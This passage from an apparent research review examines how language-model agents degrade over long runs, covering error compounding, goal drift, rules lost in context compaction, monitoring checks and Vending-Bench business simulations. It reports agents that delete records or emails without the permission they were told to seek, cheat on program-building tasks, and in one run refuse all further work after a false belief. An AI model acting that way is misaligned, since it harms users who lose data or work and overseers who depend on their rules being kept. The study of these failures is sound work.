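Decay can break this guarantee in two ways. If sensor drift makes the robot overestimate its distance from the stairs by 20 centimetres, the monitor will brake too late. If wear reduces the braking rate to 0.4, the robot needs 1.25 metres to stop, and even a perfectly timed switch will fail. The monitor and the fallback therefore need their own health checks, preferably with sensors that the main controller does not use.

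The design also assumes that a safe fallback exists. A delivery robot in a corridor can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so the automatic ground-collision system on the F-16 fighter levels the wings and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. For the STRANDS robots, stopping protected bystanders but could leave a robot unable to reach its charger. When something pressed a robot's bumper, a hardware switch cut its drive, and the robot had to ask people nearby to push it clear. Of 325 such recovery attempts, 148 failed. *SAFE* proposes that an alarm should either end the task or bring in a human monitor. Bringing in a monitor requires somebody who is ready to act, as with a driver taking over from an automated car.

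A software agent may have no safe way to stop halfway through a job. If it is moving customer records from one database to another, stopping abruptly could leave some records in both and others in neither. A Simplex design for this agent would need a simple, tested script to undo the partial transfer, and the monitor would have to switch to that script before the agent deletes the original records.

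## Experiments on language-model agents over longer runs

In most controlled experiments, language models get more steps wrong late in a run than early. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the model's own earlier errors, the amount of text it must read or the number of steps it must carry out. Much of the evidence comes from small or older models on artificial tasks, where a researcher can check every step.

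### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

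Some of this early drop may not be decay, because the first turn is easier than later ones. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to repeat the number it looked up. Later, it has to add to a total that typically reaches several hundred after 100 turns.

The experiment with planted errors avoids this problem by comparing accuracy at turn 100 after histories with different numbers of mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call the harmful effect of past mistakes self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, so size had largely removed the effect of length, but planted errors still made them less accurate.

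The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not refer to their earlier answers in their written reasoning, which may be why planted errors did not affect them. For models that do not reason, deleting earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, but asking them to check their answers did not eliminate it.

### How one error leads to another

Self-conditioning fits the definition of competence decay, but it can't explain a run's first mistake, because until then the history contains no errors to imitate. So if a single mistake ruins the job, self-conditioning doesn't affect how many runs succeed. It matters in jobs where an agent can recover from a mistake, such as most programming.

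Wang and colleagues collected evidence of the same pattern in working agents. When GPT-4 edited code through a harness called SWE-agent, 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but after a failed edit the rate was 57.2%. Part of that gap may exist because failed edits are more common on hard problems. More convincing evidence comes from repeated runs of the Toolathlon benchmark, compared with the model and task held fixed. After a tool call departed from the expected sequence, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too.

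Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much correcting errors helps runs survive. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never corrects an error, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting one at each step, about 60% survive.

The hazard rises even though these probabilities stay constant during the run, because every run starts without an error and a growing share of the surviving runs contain one. Without recovery, the hazard climbs from zero towards 3% per step, while with recovery it levels off at just under 0.5%.

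### Longer inputs

A long input can reduce accuracy even if it contains no mistakes. *Context Rot* (2025), from the AI database company Chroma, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Their performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. The tests varied input length and did not follow an agent through a run. But an agent's input usually grows as it works, so the same effect should make its later steps less reliable.

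A small amount of extra text can lower accuracy. In Zhao's arithmetic chains, each step used the next entry in two lists of numbers. When Zhao doubled the length of the lists but still asked for only the first 24 results, Qwen3-8B's chance of getting all 24 right fell by 11.5 percentage points. The longer lists added 144 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). With the longer lists, asking for 48 results instead of 24 lowered accuracy on the first 24 by another 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from random variation.

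In tests of gpt-oss-20b with 48 and 96 steps, longer lists lowered its score by 16.9 points and asking for more steps lowered it by 11.4. The second figure is less certain because that comparison also removed a sentence from the instructions. The results suggest that input length and step count can both affect performance, and that their relative effects differ between models.

Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a 48-step chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value. The model's failure rate per six-step block was between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. This resembles a restart that preserves the task's state perfectly. A real agent would get the same benefit only if somebody could verify the value it started from.

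### Instructions spread over several turns

Many users explain what they want a little at a time. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested the effect of this by splitting complete instructions into short pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later turns.

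"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports on more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries. Average performance was 90% when models received the full instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces over several turns. The abstract gives a drop of 39%, larger than those two averages imply, perhaps because it averages the relative drops of individual models and tasks.

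The models' best attempts were only slightly worse in the split version, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same instruction grew much wider. Models often guessed at missing details and gave a full answer too early. They then relied on that answer even after new information showed it was wrong.

This drop already appears in two-turn conversations, so it is not a gradual decline. It comes from incomplete instructions, and an agent that has all its instructions at the start may avoid it. But an agent that works for weeks will probably receive new requirements along the way, and each one could lead to the same mistake. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations go worse than their simulated ones, in which the user always supplied everything the model needed by the end.

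### Mittal's study of decay

Mittal set out to measure decay directly, in 10,664 runs with nine models. Six were open models, from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3. The others were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Claude-3-Haiku, small commercial models that were already old when the study appeared in September 2026. In three of the four tasks, the model carried out a series of operations to update account balances, track a variable or edit a short string. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to find the next one. A simulator checked the answers exactly, so the results do not depend on another model's judgement.

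Mittal takes the fall in step accuracy from 0.58 to 0.44 as evidence that the hazard rises during a run. But because errors in these tasks carry forward, a constant hazard could produce the same two averages. Suppose that 37% of 32-step runs go wrong at the first step, the rest have a 1.3% risk of error at every step, and no run recovers. Average accuracy is then 0.58 over the first eleven steps and 0.44 over the last eleven.

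In Mittal's runs, the first error tended to come about a third of the way through, later than in the example. To show that the hazard rises, Mittal would have to report the error rate at each step among runs with no earlier error.

Mittal's main claim is that success falls geometrically with the number of steps, as it would if the chance of error per step were constant. This conflicts with the claim that the hazard rises. A geometric curve fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it was compared only with a straight line and a sudden threshold. None of the three curves describes a gradually rising hazard, so the comparison could not have identified one.

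If the chance of error per link is constant, the success rate for 16 links should be the square of the rate for 8. In the tool-calling task, some models' success rates fell much faster than this as the number of links increased.

| Model | Success with 8 links | Success with 16 links | Expected with 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
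| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

All the success rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each. With so few runs, DeepSeek-V3's shortfall could be chance, but Qwen2.5-72B's is too large for that. Either a rising hazard or a longer task being harder from the start, as in Zhao's experiments, would explain Qwen2.5-72B's shortfall. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models were at or near a perfect score with two links, but the published results show seven. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had a success rate of only 0.20 with two links and 0.53 with four.

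Mittal also claims that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context, and tested this by running the three tasks that involve a series of operations in three versions. The table converts the published slopes into changes in the odds of success.

| Version | What the model sees | Fall in the odds of success when operations double |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | 36% |
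| Compressed | One operation per turn, with recent turns and a carried-over state | 50% |
| Padded | All the operations in one message | 33% |

Mittal argues that if a long context were the cause, shortening it should have helped. But compressing it also removed information, and Mittal's own explanation is that the models lost the record of their earlier work. The longest runs had only 32 operations, so their contexts were probably short compared with a working agent's. Unlike Zhao's longer lists, none of the versions added text while keeping the number of operations fixed.

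The comparison is good evidence that cutting the history can do harm, but it does not show that a long context is harmless. In the running-sum experiment, by contrast, deleting earlier turns helped. Both results make sense if deleting history helps when it mostly contains errors and hurts when the model still needs it.

Mittal's estimated success rates for other benchmarks, 42% for 8 steps and 24% for 100, do not follow from the study's own figures. They supposedly come from applying the geometric law to a mean reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%, and to the hundredth power it is practically zero. No single per-step accuracy could produce both estimates, because the first requires about 90% and the second about 98.6%.

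Mittal may have calculated a projection for each model-task pair and then averaged them. If about a quarter of the pairs almost never failed, the average would stay near 24% even at 100 steps. In that case the estimates would reflect the mix of models and tasks in the study and would be of little use for judging any particular agent.

### Half-lives and METR's tasks

Mittal's rising hazard also conflicts with Ord's 2025 half-life model, in which the hazard is constant. An agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord measures length by how long a human needs for the task, so the hazard is per minute of human work, not per step or per hour of the agent's running time.

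Under the constant-hazard model, the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 15 minutes at 80% success and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 25%. Across models, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that tasks had to be roughly one-fifth as long for 80% success as for 50%, a ratio of 20%. If one Weibull curve described every task, that ratio would correspond to a *k* of about 0.7, which means the hazard would fall as a task went on.

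The choice of curve makes a large difference at high reliability. An agent with a half-life of one hour and a constant hazard should complete 52-second tasks 99% of the time. With a Weibull *k* of 0.6, it should reach 99% only on tasks of about 3 seconds or less. Ord notes in the 2026 essay that METR's own curve gives a 99% task length about 20 times longer than the Weibull does, and that the data cannot show which is right. METR's results are therefore a poor guide to the reliability of the small steps that make up a long run.

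Zhao used repeated runs of the same task to account for the mix of easy and hard tasks in METR's data, a problem Ord had noted in a footnote in 2025. If the hazard within each task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. If *k* is 2, they should both succeed as often as a single run of a 1.4-hour task, because the risk of failure rises during a task.

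Zhao applied this test to models with a half-life of at least 100 minutes, including o3 and GPT-5, and paired runs from different batches to reduce the effect of shared conditions. All five models in METR's first data release showed a rising hazard, as did three of the five models with enough data in the second. But none of the ten models in the second release clearly showed a rising hazard when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

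The test also relies on an assumption about the early steps of long tasks, and Zhao's arithmetic experiments contradicted that assumption. METR's data are therefore compatible with decay but do not establish it.

Task difficulty also complicates the use of run length as a warning sign. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 9,374 runs by software engineering agents. Longer runs were more likely to fail, but the relationship reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty. A monitor that raised an alarm just because a run was long would often interrupt an agent making progress on a hard problem.

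### Drift away from a goal

An agent can also carry out each step correctly while drifting from what the user asked for. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then placed them in situations that encouraged a competing one. Every model drifted to some degree. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context, which resembles self-conditioning.

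*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* covers far more runs (84,540) but is less informative about decay. In its waiting game, a model could end the game at any of 20 steps by taking one point, or wait until the end for two points. About a sixth of the runs ended early, and over a third of those ended at the first step, before anything could have built up in the context.

Telling the model to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of taking the point at each step by almost nine. Taking the point was a permitted move, so the study measures persistence rather than step accuracy.

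Early on, the models' most common reason for taking the point was craving, but in the last six steps about 20% of their explanations cited fatigue. The study suggests that the models were reproducing how people write about self-control rather than becoming exhausted. Operators should not treat a model's claim of fatigue as a measurement of declining competence.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. They measured drift as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. They tested two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen2-7B. In one task, the model had to keep to a formal format while the user asked for a more conversational style. In the other, it played the customer in simulated shopping and airline conversations. The divergence varied from turn to turn but did not keep growing.

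To explain this, they proposed that a force pulls the divergence *D* back towards a resting level. They fitted the change from one turn to the next with a straight line, *a* + *bD*, which is zero at the resting level, *D* = −*a*/*b*. If *a* is 4 and *b* is −0.2, for example, the divergence rises by 2 at 10, stays the same at 20 and falls by 2 at 30. For Llama-3.1-8B, they estimated a resting level of 20.4. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered this to 17.6.

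Conversations of eight to ten turns are weak evidence that divergence has a limit. In such a short series, the fitted *b* tends to be negative even for a random walk, which has no resting level. Divergence from GPT-4.1 also doesn't measure mistakes, because a model can differ from GPT-4.1 and still be right. There is better evidence that reminders help, because a second model that graded the replies also gave higher scores after reminders.

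Even if a decline levels off, performance may by then be too low to be useful. In Şenol's conversations, for example, accuracy was so low after the first twenty turns that it could barely fall further.

### The frontier models of late 2026

None of these experiments tracked the step accuracy of a leading late-2026 model through a long run. Sinha and colleagues tested the frontier models of 2025, but only on how many additions they could complete in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the risk of error was the same for every addition, GPT-5's error rate would be about one in 10,000. The test does not show whether that risk was constant or rose towards the end.

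METR periodically adds new models to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but skips some releases and measures others after a delay. The results are based on whether an agent completes each task, so they can't show how accuracy changes within a run.

Decay also becomes harder to measure as models improve. CUSUM takes about 240,000 graded steps to detect a rise from one error per 10,000 steps to two, compared with 446 for a rise from 5% to 10%, according to its delay approximation.

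Results from older models do not clearly predict how the newest models will perform over long runs. Reasoning protected the Qwen3 models from planted errors, and the newest models generally reason too. But Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b also reasoned in Zhao's chains, and risk still built up faster in the second half.

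## Experiments on rules lost when context is summarised

An agent can keep its skill but lose the rules it was working under when its context is summarised. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a company's invoices to a new database, and tells it to leave the tax module alone and ask before deleting any records. Several hours later, the context window is nearly full, and the harness replaces the conversation with a summary.

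| In the context before | In the summary | Where else the agent can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Move the invoices to the new database | Kept | The half-finished migration script |
| 14 of 20 tables copied | Kept | The new database |
| Why some dates failed to convert, and the fix | Cut to one line | The script |
| 3,000 lines of test output | Dropped | Run the tests again |
| Leave the tax module alone | Dropped | Nowhere |
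| Ask before deleting any records | Dropped | Nowhere |

The agent copies the last six tables, and every test passes. It then deletes the old records without asking, because its context no longer includes the rule against doing so. If a step is correct only when it follows the user's rules, the agent became less competent at that step when the harness compacted the context.

### Violations before and after compaction

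In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, had them work on ordinary tasks, and then asked for something that would break it. For example, a rule forbids email to addresses outside the company, and the user later asks the agent to send one. A program, rather than another model, counted violations by checking the agent's tool call for the forbidden action.

The study covers seven models and 1,323 episodes, split evenly among seven conditions, so each overall rate is based on 189 episodes. Agents that never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes. Agents with the rule in full view never took it, but after one compaction they took it in 30% of episodes. Compaction therefore undid nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

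After compaction, the share of episodes in which a model broke the rule ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek broke the rule less often, in 37% of episodes, when it had never been given the rule. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending request look normal, but with 27 episodes per condition, the difference between DeepSeek's two rates could be due to chance.

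Most violations involved rules specific to a company, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write only in English. Compaction raised the violation rate for these rules by 50 percentage points, but by only 6 points for rules that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

Agents never broke the rule when it survived the summary, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary dropped it. These figures include episodes from conditions other than plain compaction, but a separate scoring of 81 compaction episodes gave similar results, with no violations in the 18 where the rule survived and violations in 40% of the other 63.

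Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand to locate the fault, then gave the summary to GLM-5.1, which broke the rule in 60% of episodes. When Chen restored the rule, the rate fell back to zero. Chen also had three models write summaries for one another, using only the company-specific rules.

| Model that wrote the summary | Violations with DeepSeek as agent | With GLM as agent | With Claude as agent |
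|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had looked immune because it wrote good summaries for itself, but it broke the rule about half the time when it worked from another model's summary. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure, not the agent. The table supports the claim about the summariser better than the claim about the agent, since Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Each figure comes from only 15 episodes.

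The 30% rate also reflects summaries that Chen deliberately kept short. Tightening the summary limit from 300 words to 15 cut the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23% and raised violations from 7% to 28%. A harness that writes long summaries should lose fewer rules at each compaction, but the losses accumulate. In a test of repeated compaction, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

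### Why task scores hardly change

Salle and colleagues tested frontier models from earlier in 2026 on much longer jobs, including reproducing a research paper's results and rebuilding a program that the agent could run but whose code it could not read. They forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest.

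Scores barely changed for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000, scored about 0.60 on the research papers at the higher thresholds and 0.38 at the lowest. The study used only three papers and two programs for these comparisons, so it could have missed modest effects. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports similar stability on a larger set of programming problems, where Kimi K2.6 solved 73.87% with its full context and 73.27% when the harness compacted at 32,000 tokens.

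The summaries preserved the rules much less well. The program-building task has three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of them and the tenth left out 1.93, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Across all summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

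Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to the way each summary builds on the last, so that once a rule is dropped, nothing restates it. The mix of models may also explain part of the rise. The two GPT models dropped more rules than Claude, and they also compacted more often, so they produced more of the late summaries.

The agent can continue the task after its context is summarised because it can recover its progress from disk. If the summary omits which functions already work, the agent can read its own code, run the program and compare the output with the original program's. The rule against using the internet appeared only in the first message, which the summary replaced. No file the agent has written records that rule, and the program can pass its tests whether or not the agent obeyed it.

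Real coding sessions show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 user instructions from 44 sessions and found that 19% were missing from the next summary. Summaries omitted 6.2% of instructions about features to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Instructions about how to work can be requirements, such as pausing for review between phases, yet summaries omitted them about as often as prohibitions. Whether an instruction survives compaction seems to depend mainly on whether it describes the product or the agent's conduct.

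These results don't show that losing the rules made agents cheat. In the program-building runs, cheating began before the first compaction. Cheating could also have caused the rules to be lost, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in a summary.

### How many rules survive

Estimates of how many rules survive summarisation vary widely with the test. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, repeatedly compressed 20 sets of agent instructions from public software projects, using Claude Code's compaction prompt. After one round 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds 10%, an average loss of about 37% of the remaining rules per round. Step-by-step procedures survived the first round better, with 83% remaining.

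These were instruction files, not live sessions. A harness that reloads such files after each compaction would not lose their rules this way. Before scoring, Zerhoudi and colleagues also cut off any output that exceeded the length limit, which may have removed rules that the summary had kept.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that summarisers kept only 17% of rules on average. They usually put one rule in the first message of a 100,000-token history and had small or open models summarise the history. Many of the histories were made by joining separate conversations, sometimes more than a hundred, so the rule may have looked like part of a finished topic. The 17% figure is therefore probably too low for one continuous job. But even for rules that occurred naturally in continuous programming runs, no summariser kept more than 28.6%.

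Many more rules survived summarisation when the history was shorter. In one set of tool-using sessions, about 90% survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long. Marking a rule as important also helped, though with one summariser this raised survival only from 9% to 22%.

After reports that an OpenClaw agent had deleted a user's emails, Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a similar test. An agent reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept the rule. The 37% is close to the rate in Chen's experiments, although the model and task were different.

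Researchers disagree about why summaries drop rules. Chen and Salle and colleagues think that a summariser keeps what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without its rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that a summariser compresses every kind of text at the same rate because it cannot distinguish rules from other text. Their own results fit this explanation poorly, since procedures survived much more often than rules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point to a rule's distance from the summary request, because rules closer to the end of the history usually survived more often.

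### Prohibitions that fade without compaction

A rule can also lose its effect while it is still in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials in which 12 models investigated a fault in a web application. At the second turn, the agent read a file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The harness did not compact the context.

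Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It followed the requirement to include the incident number every time. Gamage argues that the growing text draws the model's attention away from the rules. Responses that follow a requirement reinforce it by adding examples to the context, whereas obeying a prohibition adds no such example. Self-conditioning could also contribute, since a model that has used bullet points once may copy its own example. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate these effects.

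The evidence for a general difference between prohibitions and requirements is weak. Gamage tracked individual rules in only four models, and most of the decline came from the bullet-point rule. All four obeyed the bans on the first person and on the word "however" at least 90% of the time. Qwen 3.5 usually left out a required closing tag, even at turn 5, and Gemma 4 31B obeyed almost every rule throughout. All eight rules concerned formatting, so the results may not apply to a ban on, say, disclosing passwords.

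Chen's explanation, deletion, and Gamage's, fading, could both be right. Chen showed that GLM-5.1 still obeyed a visible rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. Gamage's contexts grew to about 35,000 tokens, so Chen's test does not rule out fading over a longer run.

### Signals of a lost rule

Task success is the wrong measure of this kind of decline. In Chen's scenarios, an agent that has lost the rule completes a request it would earlier have refused, so the number of completed requests would rise. A CUSUM on graded tasks would raise no alarm unless the grader also checked the rules. Counting violations is more direct, but an agent that has lost a rule about outside email commits no violation until somebody asks for such an email, so the warning comes too late to prevent the first one.

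An operator can check after every compaction whether the new context still states each rule. This can reveal a missing rule before the agent takes another step. Many of the missing rules would never have led to a violation, but flagging them does little harm because the harness can put them back.

Checks for whether a summary has preserved a rule can be wrong. Salle and colleagues used a language model to look for each rule, and its labels closely matched those of a person who labelled 110 summaries. In 16 of the 21 cases where the labels differed, the model counted a rule as preserved when the person considered it lost. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched for key words, and human reviewers judged that 28% of the rules this test counted as preserved had been weakened. Such a test could count "Never delete records without approval" as preserved even if the summary had changed it to "delete records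 after review". One of the three models that Chen used to re-score summaries marked every rule as dropped, which would make it useless as a monitor.

To detect a rule that is still present in the text but no longer followed, the operator has to test the agent's behaviour. Wang, Zhang and colleagues added a question to the end of the context with two possible answers, one of which broke the rule. An operator could run this kind of known-answer test on a copy of the session, which would test the agent in its current state without reminding the working agent of the rule. The test should cover prohibitions separately, because in Gamage's trials a monitor that checked only for the incident number would have detected no problem with Mistral.

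### Keeping rules outside the summary

Pinning means storing the rules separately and copying them word for word into the context after each compaction. In Chen's tests this took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all 189 episodes. It remained effective when 15 unrelated rules were pinned alongside the relevant one. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in an ordinary uncompacted context, so pinning did not make them refuse legitimate work. Putting the rule in the system message, which many harnesses preserve, worked equally well.

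To identify the rules that users give during a session, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any rule it found to a separate list. The list held 90% to 95% of the rules, while the summaries alone held 1% to 12%. When the harness added the list to the summary, the share of test questions answered in line with the rules rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Each question had only two possible answers, so 54% is little better than guessing. A working version would also need a way to remove rules that the user has withdrawn.

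Zerhoudi and colleagues use a classifier to sort every line of an agent's instructions by type, then keep safety rules and procedures unchanged and compress the rest. A final check confirms that each rule is still there and flags the result as unsafe if the rules do not fit. Over five rounds, this method kept 96% of the rules that the classifier had recognised, a figure that excludes any rules the classifier missed.

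Rules phrased as facts are the hardest to recognise. A standard classifier found 62% of them, missing statements such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Asking instead whether removing a line could make some action unsafe raised the share found to 90%. Such rules are common in medicine. About half of the safety sentences that Zerhoudi and colleagues took from US drug labels were statements of fact.

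Restoring a rule also does not correct other errors in the summary. In the inbox experiment, the user restated the rule immediately after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session that Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam. A restored rule contradicts the task in such a summary.

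### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

A summary can also present an uncertain result as fact. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents cases in which Claude Code stopped a command that had run too long, and the summary then recorded the partial output as a confirmed result. In later sessions, Claude Code accepted the result without checking it. A list of pinned rules would not catch this, so the harness also needs a way to test the summary.

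The difficulty is that once the summary has replaced the context, everything the agent does follows from it. An agent with a wrong summary behaves consistently with the error, as the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot did. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, get an independent comparison by delaying the switch:

1. When the context reaches the threshold, a second process starts writing the summary while the agent keeps working from the full context.
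2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps.
3. A language model checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints behind those steps and supports the same plan.
4. If it does, the agent continues from the summary and the new steps. If it does not, the system repairs the summary first.

In one case from the traces, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. After an ordinary compaction, the summary contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the program broke. An agent working from the full context would have left the second file alone and started testing, which would have exposed the error.

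Chen, Pan and colleagues tested Slipstream with two open models on programming and web-research tasks. It raised success rates in all 12 comparisons, by between 1.3 and 8.8 percentage points, and cut running time by 11% to 40%. When they let the agent keep working during compaction but didn't check the summary, success rates stayed close to those of ordinary compaction, so the gain came from the check. The check rejected between 1.0% and 8.5% of summaries, depending on the task and settings. About 90% of the failures they found in ordinary compaction were omissions.

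The benefit may be smaller for stronger models. The programming tests used models with 9 and 36 billion parameters and compacted the context at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues used thresholds at least twenty times higher and found that the models with the largest context windows lost little task performance, so there was little to recover.

Slipstream is also better suited to protecting the task than to protecting the rules. Its check covers only information that the next few steps use, and most of the errors that changed the agent's course did so within three steps. If the agent spends those steps fixing a test, the check won't cover a rule about outside email. The summary could pass without the rule, and the loss might not show until the agent sends an email days later.

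## Long business trials and production logs

Most controlled experiments on language-model agents last minutes or hours. Longer records come from trials in which agents run a business, and from the logs and complaints of people who use agents at work. These records are closer to real use, but the task, harness or model often changes partway through, so a fall in performance can have causes other than decay.

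### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on running a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It searched the web for suppliers, ordered stock by email and told a sub-agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect cash. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and an economic model calculated daily sales from prices, product variety, weather and season. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could keep notes outside that window. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

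None of the individual tasks is hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the nine models, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who did one run. But it sold nothing in its worst run, and every model, on average, stopped making sales before its runs ended.

Most derailments began with a false belief about a delivery. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods were there, although they might not arrive until later in the day, and sent the sub-agent to stock them. The sub-agent found nothing to stock and reported an error. Checking again later would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for a bigger explanation.

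In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When it kept being charged the daily fee, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI, then refused to do any more work. After a similar mistake, o3-mini started writing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages. A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on an email, realised that its goods had arrived and made some sales.

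The false belief is a form of state drift, but the collapse that follows is sudden. Although each failed run broke at a single point, average sales across many runs would decline gradually even if the chance of derailment were the same for every order.

### Full memory as an explanation

Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents failed because their 30,000-token memory had filled up. The table gives averages for each model.

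| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.17, which Backlund and Petersson take as evidence that a growing input does not fully explain the failures. But the low figure depends on Gemini 2.0 Pro. The correlation among the other eight models is 0.81.

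That higher correlation wouldn't show that a full memory causes failure either. A model that sends few messages per simulated day takes more days both to fill its memory and to make its first serious mistake. The timing of failures is better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its input had stopped growing, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually failed long before its memory was full. GPT-4o mini also declined with only 10,000 tokens of memory, although it did worse with larger memories than with smaller ones.

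Once an agent's memory is full, new messages push out old ones. The agent can then lose a supplier's terms that it never wrote down, while its recent mistakes remain in memory. The experiment limited the amount of text in memory but didn't limit the errors that text could contain.

Falling activity would have been a useful warning sign in some runs. As o3-mini used its tools less, its net worth levelled off and then declined, because it had stopped restocking but was still charged the daily fee. The average over all runs exaggerates this pattern because fewer runs lasted into the later days.

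### A simulated year with newer models

Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, later made a harder version of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which agents run the machine for a full simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds, but agents have better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

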